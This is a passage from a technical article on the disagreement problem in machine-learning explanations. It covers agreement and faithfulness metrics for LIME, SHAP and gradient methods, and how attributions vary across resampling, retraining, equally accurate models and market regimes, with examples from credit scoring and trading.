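Sign agreement replaces the condition on ranks with $s_A(i)=s_B(i)$, and signed rank agreement requires both conditions. The remaining two measures compare the order of any $n$ features that the user cares about. Rank correlation runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones, and without ties it is

$$\text{rank correlation}=1-\frac{6\sum_i\big(r_A(i)-r_B(i)\big)^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

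Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

Suppose two explainers return these top-five lists for one "sell" signal, where a plus means that the feature pushed towards selling:

| Rank | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Momentum (+) | Volatility (+) |
| 2 | Volatility (+) | Momentum (+) |
| 3 | Trading volume (+) | Bid-ask spread (−) |
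| 4 | Bid-ask spread (−) | Trading volume (+) |
| 5 | Interest rates (+) | Interest rates (−) |

The scores for this pair run from perfect agreement to none:

| Measure | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 1 | Both lists contain the same five features |
| Rank agreement | 0.2 | Only interest rates have the same position |
| Sign agreement | 0.8 | Four of the five features have the same sign |
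| Signed rank agreement | 0 | No feature has both the same position and the same sign |
| Rank correlation | 0.8 | Four features move by one place each, so the formula gives 1 − 24/120 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.8 | Eight of the ten pairs are in the same order |

Feature agreement also depends on how many features we compare. It is 0 for the first feature alone, 1 for the first two and 2/3 for the first three. Krishna and colleagues also tried a softer version of rank agreement, which gives partial credit to features a few places apart and scores this pair at 0.84 instead of 0.2. A reviewer deciding which inputs to check for errors could treat the two lists as equivalent, but a trader who reads only the top line would see a different feature in each.

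### What the measurements found

Krishna and colleagues used two tabular datasets. German Credit has 20 features for 1,000 loan applicants, and the models sort the applicants into low and high risk of default. COMPAS has seven features for 4,937 criminal defendants and is named after a commercial tool that judges use to estimate the risk of reoffending. On each dataset, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees; the last two each combine many decision trees. They also used a neural network that sorts news sentences by topic and another that recognizes objects in photographs.

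The researchers compared six explainers: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, integrated gradients, gradient times input (which multiplies each gradient by the input's value) and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over points around the case). For the explainers that rely on sampling, they either added samples until the results settled or used many more than earlier work recommended, so sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement they found.

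A disagreement counted as non-trivial if rank correlation was below 0.5 or any other measure was below 0.75. For the neural network trained on COMPAS, the comparison covered the top five of the seven features. Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures. The averages also obscured sharp conflicts over individual defendants. For 14 of the 15 pairs of explainers, the rank correlation was negative for multiple defendants, meaning that the two explainers tended to rank the features in opposite orders.

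Chance could account for much of the agreement in the higher scores. Two random top-five lists drawn from seven features must share at least three features, and on average they share 71%. Two random orderings agree on half of all pairs on average, but random lists match in only 14% of positions. A feature agreement of 0.75 on COMPAS would count as trivial disagreement, even though it is barely better than the 0.71 expected by chance.

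Rank agreement and signed rank agreement fell for all the models trained on COMPAS as the researchers compared more features. Since rank agreement is the average rate at which the first $k$ positions match, the fall means that the explainers matched more often near the top of the list than further down. This is mildly reassuring for someone who reads only the first one or two features. Feature agreement, by contrast, must reach 1 once the lists include every feature.

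The effect of model type was less clear. Disagreement was about as strong for the neural networks as for the logistic regressions, or stronger, on both datasets, and it was about the same for random forests and boosted trees. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with a model's complexity, because a complex model is harder to approximate with a simple one. The evidence for this is thin. Tree models have no gradients, so only LIME and KernelSHAP could explain them, and the comparison between random forests and boosted trees rests on that one pair of methods.

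On German Credit, rank agreement and signed rank agreement were lower than on COMPAS for both the logistic regression and the neural network. Krishna and colleagues point out that German Credit's 20 features can be ordered in far more ways than COMPAS's seven. Chance alone would lower rank agreement from 14% to 5%, so the lower agreement doesn't show that credit models are especially hard to explain. They also tested datasets with up to 128 features, using rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, whose chance levels don't depend on the number of features. They found no drastic change overall, although LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the largest dataset.

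On tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, as did gradient times input with integrated gradients. The first two methods measure how sensitive the output is to the input, while the other two also take the size of the input into account. Methods from different pairs consistently disagreed more. This fits the mathematics of the momentum model, where methods that measure similar things give similar lists.

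Explanation methods disagreed more on text than on tabular data. For the top 11 words in each news sentence, about a quarter of its length, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The plain gradient and gradient times input still shared 61% of their top words, compared with about 25% expected by chance. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.273, and KernelSHAP's was 0.113.

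For photographs, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP attributed the output to whole regions of each picture and agreed closely, with a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. The regions came from maps that outline objects, so most pictures probably had few of them, which makes agreement easier. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad attributed the output to single pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001.

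*AGREE*, a later paper by Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), found the same sensitivity to the number of features when explaining neural networks trained on eight public datasets. With 500 features from the IMDB film-review dataset, feature agreement between explainers dropped to almost zero in many cases. The researchers regard this as a weakness of the measure, since two explanations could be similar overall but share few top features. That may be right, but a person who sees only the top features would still see two different lists.

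### How data scientists settle a conflict

Krishna and colleagues next showed conflicting explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network, with all seven features and their attributions. Participants were told to assume the model had correctly predicted a high risk. In 68% of responses, they said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

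The researchers selected the cases, so that figure doesn't estimate how often explainers disagree. They also describe the selection inconsistently. The main text says they chose cases with high disagreement, but an appendix says they chose the case with the highest rank correlation for each pair of explainers.

Participants who saw a disagreement had to say which explanation they would rely on. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". When they did choose, they picked KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7.0% of those that involved it. KernelSHAP's share was about 80% among people from companies and 60% among academics.

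Participants gave three main kinds of reason:

- In 33% of responses, they said that one method was inherently better, because of its theory, its stability or how recently its paper had come out.
- In 32%, they said that one explanation matched their intuition better.
- In 23%, they said that LIME and SHAP suited tabular data.

The first and third reasons concern a method's reputation, and none of the three involves testing the explanation against the model. Choosing by intuition also favours the more plausible explanation, and plausibility is a poor guide if the model has learned something absurd, as the newsgroup classifier did when it relied on message headers.

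The set-up may have encouraged these answers. Participants couldn't run the model or change an input, so they had little to rely on except reputation and intuition. Some asked for more information or said they would consult an expert. Probably the best answer came from a participant who said her choice depends on whether she wants to compare the person with some baseline or understand the model's local behaviour.

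Krishna and colleagues also asked how participants dealt with disagreements in their own work. Of the 14 people who had reported such disagreements, seven relied on arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method or one with good documentation. Five were unsure or had no way of resolving disagreements, and two suggested using a measure of faithfulness. The widely quoted figure of 86% combines the first two groups, so it represents only 12 people.

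A newer survey, also small, is consistent with this. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used explanations. Fifteen (44.1%) said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge. The same share had difficulty explaining the results to end users, and 26.5% were unsure how to set a method's parameters.

Most respondents (24 people) had used feature attributions, and together they named 16 techniques. Respondents could select several reasons for choosing a method. The most common were ease of implementation or good documentation (52.9%) and popularity (47.1%), while 29.4% cited rigorous research. The survey covers many fields, and only 8.8% of respondents gave regulatory compliance as a goal, so practice at regulated lenders may differ.

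Respondents most often checked their explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge, which 44.1% did. This can catch a model that relies on something silly, but it has the same problem as choosing by intuition. Another 35.3% used quantitative measures, which should avoid that problem if the measures work.

### Whether a quality test can pick the right explainer

A reliable test of faithfulness would settle many disagreements, since we could keep the explainer that scored best. Researchers have proposed many tests, but these conflict too. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), Barr, Fatsi and their colleagues at the American bank Capital One compared measures of faithfulness for explanations of tabular classification models. They concluded that the measures don't agree and leave users unsure which explanation is the most faithful.

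Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show how this can happen with three established tests. Two of them examine a set of features $R$ that an explanation selects as the reasons for an output. Sufficiency measures how far the model's score $s$ falls when only those features remain, and comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when they are removed:

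$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x_R),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x_{\setminus R}).$$

A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency, because the selected features can support the output on their own, and high comprehensiveness, because the output depends on them. The two measures can favour different explanations, even though they seem closely related.

Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a refusal probability of 0.9, based on missed payments, debt and income. One explainer names missed payments as the main reason, and another names debt. We remove features by setting them to neutral values and get these invented results:

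| Reason named | Probability with only that feature | Probability without that feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Debt | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Sufficiency ranks missed payments above debt because they support a refusal fairly well alone. Comprehensiveness ranks debt higher because the model combines debt with income, and that combination keeps the refusal probability at 0.8 even without the missed payments. Both tests are correct about the model, so the choice depends on what the applicant wants to know. She needs sufficiency to find out whether her missed payments alone could justify the refusal, and comprehensiveness to find out what would have happened without them.

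Infidelity, the third test, examines the attributions themselves. It subtracts a change $I$ from the case, uses the attributions $\phi$ to predict how far the score will fall, and averages the squared error over many such changes:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

A lower value is better, but which method gets it can depend on the input changes we choose. Take the momentum model $ab^2$, with momentum $a = 2$ and volatility $b = 1$. The gradient is 1 for momentum and 4 for volatility. The Shapley values from a zero reference are 1 and 1, or 1/2 and 1 per unit of input. If we lower both inputs by 0.1, the score falls by 0.461. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.5 and the Shapley values predict 0.15, so the gradient is closer. If we set both inputs to zero, the score falls by 2, which the Shapley values predict exactly, while the gradient predicts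 a fall of 6.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three tests can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that this isn't always a measurement error, because the word "faithful" doesn't settle which altered inputs to compare with the case, what counts as a good response from the model, or how to combine the results. They think the purpose of the explanation should justify each choice. This seems right, so a faithfulness score means little until someone states what the explanation is for. People may still disagree about that purpose, since a lender and a refused applicant may want different things from the same explanation.

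*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two tests of whether an explanation is faithful, using written explanations from language models rather than attributions. The tests gave opposite results on an average of 48.3% of common-sense questions across four models, close to the 50% expected if both tests were coin tosses. The rate ranged from 35.8% to 54.2%.

We can also try to test the tests. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduced a measure called diagnosticity. It is the probability that a test $F$ prefers explanation $u$ to explanation $v$ when $u$ really is more faithful:

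$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v\mid u\succ v).$$

It is hard to know which explanation is more faithful. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes the usual workaround, which is to check whether a test can distinguish random explanations from non-random ones. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did this better than the other tests. But distinguishing SHAP from random numbers is much easier than determining whether SHAP or LIME is more faithful. The loan example shows that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can still disagree about two reasonable explanations.

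Some datasets include reference explanations that a method's output can be checked against. *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2022) mentions a collection of texts in which people marked the passages that justify each label, but notes that most real datasets have nothing similar. These marks record why a person would choose the label, but a model may have chosen it for other reasons.

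Even a well-chosen test applies only to the data used for it. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines measures of faithfulness that depend on the distribution of cases the model is used on. An explainer that scored well on last year's loan applicants could therefore score worse on this year's, even if neither the model nor the explainer had changed.

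Testing is still useful, though it is probably better at catching very bad explanations than at choosing between two decent ones. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a test called Faithfulness Estimate, which changes the features and checks whether those with large attributions move the prediction most. A score near −1 means the explanation has the importance of the features backwards, and a developer could reasonably discard it whatever its purpose.

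### Averaging across explainers

If no test can pick a winner, we could combine the explainers instead. The simplest way is to convert each explainer's attributions to ranks, which removes the differences in scale, and average the ranks. With $m$ explainers, feature $j$ gets

$$\bar r_j=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_{ij}.$$

The AGREE method from Pirie and colleagues gives more weight to explainers that agree with the others. One version measures agreement by overlap in the top features. Another checks whether the same cases near the one being explained are similar under both explainers, which uses all the features, not only the top few.

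Pirie and colleagues had no correct explanations to compare with, so they tested the combined ones indirectly. They used a simple predictor that bases each prediction on the five most similar cases, and weighted the features in that comparison by their combined importance. Good weights should improve the predictions, or at least not worsen them. AGREE matched or beat plain averaging on seven of the eight datasets for explanations of single decisions, but brought no significant improvement for explanations of a whole model.

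These results are modest, since a tie counts in AGREE's favour. The test checks whether the highly ranked features help predict the outcome, so it doesn't measure faithfulness directly. If the neural network had ignored a useful feature, an explanation that wrongly credited that feature might still improve the simple predictor's results.

Combining explainers gives the reader one list instead of several, and averaging can reduce the effect of one explainer's random error. It works less well when several explainers share the same error. Suppose we explain the momentum model with integrated gradients, Shapley values and the plain gradient, using today's volatility as part of the reference. The first two then rank momentum first and give volatility an attribution of zero, while the gradient ranks volatility first. Momentum comes first in the combined ranking, with an average rank of 4/3 against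 5/3 for volatility, even though halving volatility would lower the score more than halving momentum. Weighting by agreement would strengthen this result, because the first two explainers agree.

The choice of explanation methods can also determine the result of a vote among them. Four of the six methods in Krishna and colleagues' experiments use gradients, and some of those are closely related. Adding SmoothGrad to a set that already includes the plain gradient counts nearly the same explanation twice. And if the methods measure different things, their average may not be a meaningful measure of any of them.

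### Training models so that explainers agree

Another approach, proposed in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to add agreement between explainers to the model's training objective, alongside good predictions. If this works, a trader or borrower is less likely to get a different explanation because someone chose a different method. The paper presents agreement as a sanity check and accepts that it doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable.

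The momentum model shows why this could help. If its score were $a+b$ instead of $ab^2$, integrated gradients, Shapley values and gradient times input would all give momentum 2 and volatility 1 from a zero reference. They would agree because the new model is simpler. But if a fall in price matters more on volatile days, the simpler model would miss that and might make worse predictions. A lender or trading firm that uses this method therefore has to check how much accuracy it loses. It also can't use the method to explain decisions an older model has made, since the retrained model may decide differently.

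Training a model so that two explainers agree can also weaken the evidence their agreement provides, because the match then shows mainly that the training worked. With an ordinary model, agreement is at least some sign that the result doesn't depend on one method's quirks. A third explainer not used in the training would be a better check, but it could still use the same reference as the other two and miss the same feature. *A Method for Evaluating the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* scores bond-default models by the correlation between LIME and SHAP, so a lender could raise its model's score by training for agreement between those two, without making either explanation more faithful.

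## When the same method changes its answer on a second run or a retrained model

A lender could avoid disagreement between explainers by picking one and never using another. That explainer may still name different drivers for the same applicant on different days. It may have drawn a different random sample, the lender may have retrained or replaced the model, or the applicant's details may have changed slightly. Researchers separate these sources by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed:

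| Source of change | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling inside the explainer | The model, the case and the explainer's settings | The past cases used as the reference, or the combinations of features that the explainer tries |
| Retraining | The data, the type of model and its settings | The random seed, which fixes things such as a network's starting weights |
| Another equally accurate model | The data and the decision | The model's type or settings |
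| A slightly different case | The model, the explainer and the reference | One or more inputs |

### Running SHAP twice on the same decision

KernelSHAP usually compares a case with a random sample of past data, because using all of it takes too long. Suppose that in the momentum model, 55% of past days had no momentum but today's volatility, and 45% had today's momentum but no volatility. Using all those days, momentum gets an attribution of 1.1 and volatility gets 0.9. A random sample of 100 days will often contain a few too many of one kind, which typically moves each attribution by about 0.1. As a result, volatility ranks above momentum in about 13% of samples. With 1,600 days, it almost never would. But if the past data had equally many days of each kind, either feature would be equally likely to rank first at any sample size.

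*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested SHAP on four tabular datasets, including German Credit and the larger Give Me Some Credit, with 45,000 borrowers and ten features. One random seed controlled the model's training, and another controlled which 100 past cases served as the reference. The researchers tried five values of one seed while holding the other fixed, then compared all ten pairs of explanations for each case. This doesn't fully separate the sources of variation on German Credit, because KernelSHAP also picks combinations of features at random there, and the seeds don't control that choice. With ten features or fewer, as in Give Me Some Credit, it could try every combination.

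They measured the distance between two explanations in several ways. One measure combines the changes in all the attributions:

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_i(\phi_i-\phi'_i)^2}.$$

Another compares only the sets of top three features, $T$ and $T'$:

$$J=1-\frac{|T\cap T'|}{|T\cup T'|}.$$

$J$ is 0 if both lists contain the same three features, 0.5 if one feature differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if all three do.

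Hwang and colleagues judged whether a distance was large by comparing it with a baseline, the distance between two randomly generated explanations. For $D$, they generated the two by randomly dividing a fixed total of 0.4 among the features. For $J$, they slightly shuffled the same ranking twice. When they explained a neural network called FT-Transformer, $J$ exceeded its baseline in 28% of pairs on German Credit and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. The share of pairs in which $D$ exceeded its baseline rounded to 0% for every model and dataset.

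The contrast owes a lot to the baselines. The one for $D$ is

$$M\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+c}\Big(1-\frac{h^2}{q}-\frac{(1-h)^2}{d-q}\Big)},$$

where $M$ is the total of 0.4, $d$ is the number of features, $h$ is the share that goes on average to the top $q$ features, and $c$ sets how closely each random division follows that pattern. The lowest value in the range they tried, which they used as the threshold, is about 0.125 for Give Me Some Credit. Explanations from random samples were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from explanations that used all the training data. Only 6.7% of these borrowers fell seriously behind on their payments, so most attributions are probably too small for a change of 0.125.

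The baseline for $J$ is strict, unlike the other, which is lenient. It lies below the smallest possible change, so the 49% is the share of pairs whose top-three lists contained different features. That is still a lot if a borrower sees only one list. Both measures correctly reflect that tiny changes are enough to reorder attributions when several are nearly equal.

The leading feature also differed in 42.9% of pairs on Give Me Some Credit, and for 67.7% of borrowers it was not the same in all five runs. On German Credit, the figures were 4.4% and 8.1%. The paper's opening example is a German Credit applicant whom the model rated a bad risk with 94% probability. One run listed the credit amount, existing credits and the loan's duration, and another listed savings, the checking account and credit history. She is an extreme case, because no feature reached her top three in at least four of the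 five runs, while three features did for the median applicant.

LIME's random copies cause the same problem. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) explains one customer's result from a credit-risk model under two sets of LIME settings. With good settings, repeated runs consistently pointed to the customer's credit bureau score and number of months with unpaid instalments. With a badly chosen neighbourhood width and penalty, each run gave a different explanation. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scores several models on an index where higher means more stable, and LIME scored lower than SHAP throughout. LIME's score also varied by model. On German Credit, it was 0.791 for a random forest but 0.636 for LightGBM, which also combines decision trees.

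### Retraining the same kind of model

Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed explanations more than resampling did on the two small datasets, while resampling changed them more on the two large ones. This makes sense because 800 applicants constrain a model less than 36,000 do. A small lender should therefore probably worry first about its model, while a large lender should worry first about its explainer's settings.

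The most direct evidence from finance is a Bank of England staff working paper, *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation* (Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained many neural networks to predict credit-card defaults among 30,000 customers in Taiwan, varying the random seed and settings such as the learning rate and the number of hidden units. They then compared each pair of networks, scoring the similarity of their explanations and predictions from 0 to 100. After adjusting for the differences in settings, the average score was 52.8 for SHAP explanations and 73.9 for predictions. A different seed alone lowered the explanation score by 3.9 points and the prediction score by 8.3.

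The gap between 52.8 and 73.9 is hard to interpret because the researchers scaled explanations and predictions separately, each from 0 for the least similar pair in the set to 100 for the most similar. One very unusual network could raise the scores of all the other pairs.

Among the networks with over 78% accuracy, a customer's most recent repayment status was the most important feature in 34% and the least important in another 34%. The customer's sex was the most important feature in either 9% or 12%, as the paper gives different figures on different pages. But 77.9% of the customers didn't default, so a model that predicted "no default" for everyone would have been almost as accurate. The networks' similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that they had learned the same amount about default.

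The paper also describes networks trained to predict the daily returns of shares in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. One share, with the ticker BDEV, was the most useful input in 12% of the networks and the least useful in 31%. Explanations of simple linear models were consistent on both tasks.

The stability of explanations can also depend on what the model is trained to minimize. A cost-sensitive credit model gives more weight to mistakes that would cost the lender more, such as approving a large loan that goes bad. Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025), in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, compared such models with ordinary ones on four public datasets. Cost-sensitive training saved money but made the feature rankings from both SHAP and LIME significantly less stable, especially when defaults were rare.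 One plausible reason is that a few expensive loans dominate the training, so the model depends heavily on which of them are in the sample. *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) also found that good predictions alone don't make a credit model reliable.

### Different models that reach the same decision

In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) trained 1,000 logistic regressions on each of ten splits of a breast-cancer dataset and grouped their SHAP explanations. Every split produced two clusters. In one split, 663 models fell into one cluster and 337 into the other, and the models in both were about 96% accurate. The explanations in one cluster gave more weight to the size of the tumour, and those in the other gave more to its shape and variability. Logistic regressions trained on COMPAS also fell into two clusters.

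The models differed only in the strength of a penalty that keeps their weights small, which varied ten-thousandfold. Random seeds had no effect because the training method was deterministic. When Bensmail fixed the penalty, all the explanations in each split fell into one cluster. This may explain why logistic regression looked so stable in the Bank of England paper, which varied the type of penalty and the fitting algorithm but apparently not the penalty's strength.

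The method may have helped create the two clusters. It subtracts the average explanation from each explanation and scales the result to a standard length. If the explanations lay along a straight line, this would turn them into exactly two points, one for each side of the average, so a gradual change could look like two distinct explanations. Bensmail also reports that both clusters contain nearly the full range of penalties, which is odd because deterministic training with nearly the same penalty should give nearly the same model.

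However, the models did differ in their predictions. In another split, a typical model from one cluster gave a malignant tumour a 72% probability of being malignant, while a typical model from the other gave it 4%. Their overall accuracy was similar, but the hospital's choice between them would matter a great deal to the patient.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) removes most such cases by comparing models only where they give the same answer. The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets. All five models agreed on 68.3% of test cases on average. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons on these cases, the rank correlation between two models' SHAP explanations was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. On COMPAS, the top-ranked feature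 was prior convictions for XGBoost, a tree-based model, and age for the logistic regression, even for defendants both models rated high-risk.

Some of this gap is expected. Trees can learn that momentum matters more on volatile days, while a logistic regression without extra features gives momentum one fixed weight. The models also agreed only on a yes or no, so their probabilities could differ. The explainer varied too, since the study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, and the two can treat unknown features differently. When the study used LIME for every model, on five datasets, the gap between the averages shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana B attributes this to LIME's linear approximation, but the mismatch between the SHAP versions could also be responsible.

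The paper overstates its evidence when it says that retraining explains none of the gap. It found that XGBoost models trained with different seeds gave identical explanations, but XGBoost makes few if any random choices with its default settings, so the new seed probably changed nothing. For pairs of neural networks of the same type, the rank correlation was below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons.

### Small changes to the case

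An explanation can also change when the case does. In *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026) used a program called DiCE to generate plausible altered versions of each case that would get a different decision. Adding random noise would be a cruder test because it can create people who couldn't exist. They kept the closest versions and measured how far each feature's SHAP attribution moved, with the same model and reference throughout. They tested logistic regression, a neural network and several tree-based models on four datasets common in fairness research, and warn that small, realistic changes can shift attributions a lot.

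A large shift in an explanation can come from the model rather than the explainer. Suppose a model relies mainly on debt for applicants who earn less than £30,000 and on missed payments for everyone else. A £200 raise could take an applicant over that threshold, and an explanation that still cited debt would then be wrong. Counterfactuals make such shifts more likely because they describe a case that would get the opposite decision. The test is better evidence of how far one person's explanation applies to someone similar than of a fault in the explainer. If the model is this sensitive to small changes, the lender may want to change it.

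### Whether the variation is an error

Variation from sampling is estimation error. Once a lender has chosen a reference, such as all its past applicants, and a way to fill in unknown features, the Shapley values for each case are fixed. A small sample gives only an estimate of them.

Variation across models is different, because each explanation may be faithful to its own model. If an applicant asks why the lender's current model refused her, it doesn't matter what another model would have relied on. But if the lender also claims that people like her default because of their debts, an equally accurate model that hardly uses debt is a good reason to doubt that claim, because it shows that the data don't settle which account is right.

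Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues describe earlier work by Dong and Rudin, who examined many equally good models of reoffending. Models that gave less importance to criminal history gave more to race, and vice versa. Anyone who saw only one model could have concluded that race hardly matters or that it matters a great deal, depending on the model.

Still, two models can match in overall accuracy without being equally good. They may treat individuals very differently, as the breast-cancer models did, and new data or expert knowledge might rule one out. A stable explanation also doesn't show that a model is right. With fixed settings, logistic regression usually has a single best solution, so it will give the same answer every time even if it oversimplifies reality.

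Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues worry that developers could exploit the differences between retrained models' explanations. A bank could train many equally accurate networks and deploy the one whose explanation its risk committee will find easiest to accept, perhaps one that gives little weight to sex. A faithfulness test wouldn't catch this, because the explanation would accurately describe the chosen model. The committee would need to see the rejected models' explanations too in order to detect it.

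### What more samples, averages and ranges can do

The usual remedies work on different sources of change:

| Remedy | Sampling inside the explainer | Retraining or another model | A slightly different case |
|---|---|---|---|
| More samples, or an average of several runs on one model | Reduces it | No effect | No effect |
| An average over many models | Reduces it | Gives a steadier summary, but not of the model in use | No effect |
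| A range or distribution | Reveals it | Reveals it if the range covers those models | Reveals it if the range covers nearby cases |

When Hwang and colleagues increased the reference sample from 100 to 1,600 cases for the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top-three features fell from 49% to 19%. On the smallest dataset, which concerns diabetes, using all the training data brought that share to about zero. On German Credit, about 9% to 13% of pairs still differed for the neural networks, probably because KernelSHAP tried only 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations of features.

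Averaging several runs has much the same effect as using a bigger sample. If KernelSHAP evaluates every combination of features, the average of five runs with 100 past cases each is identical to one run with all 500. Running SHAP for 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each, so a lender could repeat it five times for a disputed refusal in under a minute.

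A lender could also replace the random sample with a fixed-size summary of typical past cases, produced by a method called K-Means. This made SHAP far more repeatable, but partly by changing what each case was compared with. It also made the explanations less accurate for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. With K-Means, 89% of explanations had different top-three features from the explanation based on all the training data, compared with only 6% for random samples.

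Averaging explanations over different models is riskier. If half of a firm's equally accurate models rely only on momentum and half only on volatility, the average explanation gives both equal weight, though no model uses both. Bensmail found that the average explanation of the breast-cancer models lay in a sparsely populated area between the clusters.

A method called RoSHAP takes account of the spread as well as the average. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, were prompted by cancer data in which models trained on different splits all classified perfectly while SHAP ranked different genes highest. Their method draws many new training sets from the same data, refits the model on each and adds up the size of each feature's attributions. The feature's score is then

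$$\text{RoSHAP}=(1-P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}.$$

$P_0$ is the share of refits in which the feature gets no credit, $m$ is its median total in the other refits, and $s$ is the standard deviation of its total.

Xiang and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 1,000 features, of which only ten were useful. Eight of the ten ranked in the top 12 after 1,000 refits, and the result was the same after only ten refits. An ordinary SHAP run ranked only four in the top 12 according to the paper's text, or five according to its table, and assigned no importance to the strongest feature. This is good evidence that refitting helps find useful features. RoSHAP doesn't directly help an applicant, though, because it ranks features over a whole dataset instead of explaining one decision.

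The formula can also hide disagreement that a supervisor might want to see. If income gets a total of 10 in half of the refits and 0 in the rest, while debt does the reverse, each has a RoSHAP score of 10. A feature that gets about 2 in every refit, with a standard deviation of 0.2, scores 20 and ranks first, although no model relied on it much.

Showing the whole distribution avoids this. For the unstable German Credit applicant, Hwang and colleagues list each feature's median attribution, its range, its highest and lowest rank, and how often it reached the top three. Savings ranked anywhere from first to fourth. But a range reflects only what the researchers varied. Five runs on one model could give a narrow range even if retraining would produce a completely different list.

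Thackshanaramana B's reliability score accounts for differences between models by averaging the rank correlation between the explanations of several models that agree on the decision. When four models' explanations had an average correlation above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the average was below 0.5. A lender that compared several models before choosing one could calculate this score without training any more models. The lender couldn't tell from a low score which explanation to believe, but it would have a good reason not to present any of them as the only account that fits the data.

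## How explanations change over time and across market regimes

A trading firm can use one explainer, run it with plenty of samples and still see the listed drivers change from month to month. Sometimes the strategy has changed, for instance because a model that used to follow momentum now reacts to volatility. The list can also change while the model stays the same, because the market has moved or because the explainer now compares each day with different past data.

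### How researchers label regimes and track attributions

Before anyone can say that explanations differ between market regimes, someone has to decide when each regime began and ended. Portelli (2026), in *Enhancing Transparency and Interpretability in AI-Driven Algorithmic Trading*, a master's thesis at the University of Malta, compares the market's rolling return $r_t$ with its mean $\mu$ and volatility $\sigma$ over 60 days:

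$$\text{regime}_t=\begin{cases}\text{bullish}&\text{if } r_t>\mu+\sigma\\ \text{bearish}&\text{if } r_t<\mu-\sigma\\ \text{sideways}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Other researchers use a clustering program to group similar months, or call a period stressed when an index of expected volatility passes a threshold. These methods can label the same month differently, and even a simple rule needs checking. In any set of numbers, at most half can lie more than one standard deviation above the average, yet 68% of the decisions that Portelli sorts by regime are labelled bullish. The labels may come from a slightly different calculation, or the mean and volatility may have been calculated over different days from the returns.

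To follow an explanation over time, researchers often average the size of each feature's attributions over a window, then slide the window forward. With 60-day windows, the importance of feature $i$ on day $t$ is

$$A_i(t)=\frac{1}{60}\sum_{s=t-59}^{t}|\phi_i(s)|.$$

Windows that end one day apart share 59 of their 60 days, so the chart looks smooth even if the daily attributions vary widely. A sudden change takes 60 days to show up in full. The formula also ignores signs. If a feature adds 2 to the score every day in spring and subtracts 2 every day in summer, its rolling importance stays at 2. Averaging the signed values instead would give zero for a window split evenly between the two seasons, wrongly suggesting that the feature had no effect.

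### Four causes of a changed explanation

Suppose a model's score is

$$f(m,v)=3m-2v,$$

where $m$ is momentum and $v$ is volatility. On a day with $m=1$ and $v=2$, the score is −1. For a linear model with independent features, each Shapley value is the feature's coefficient times its distance from the reference average:

$$\phi_i=a_i(x_i-\mu_i).$$

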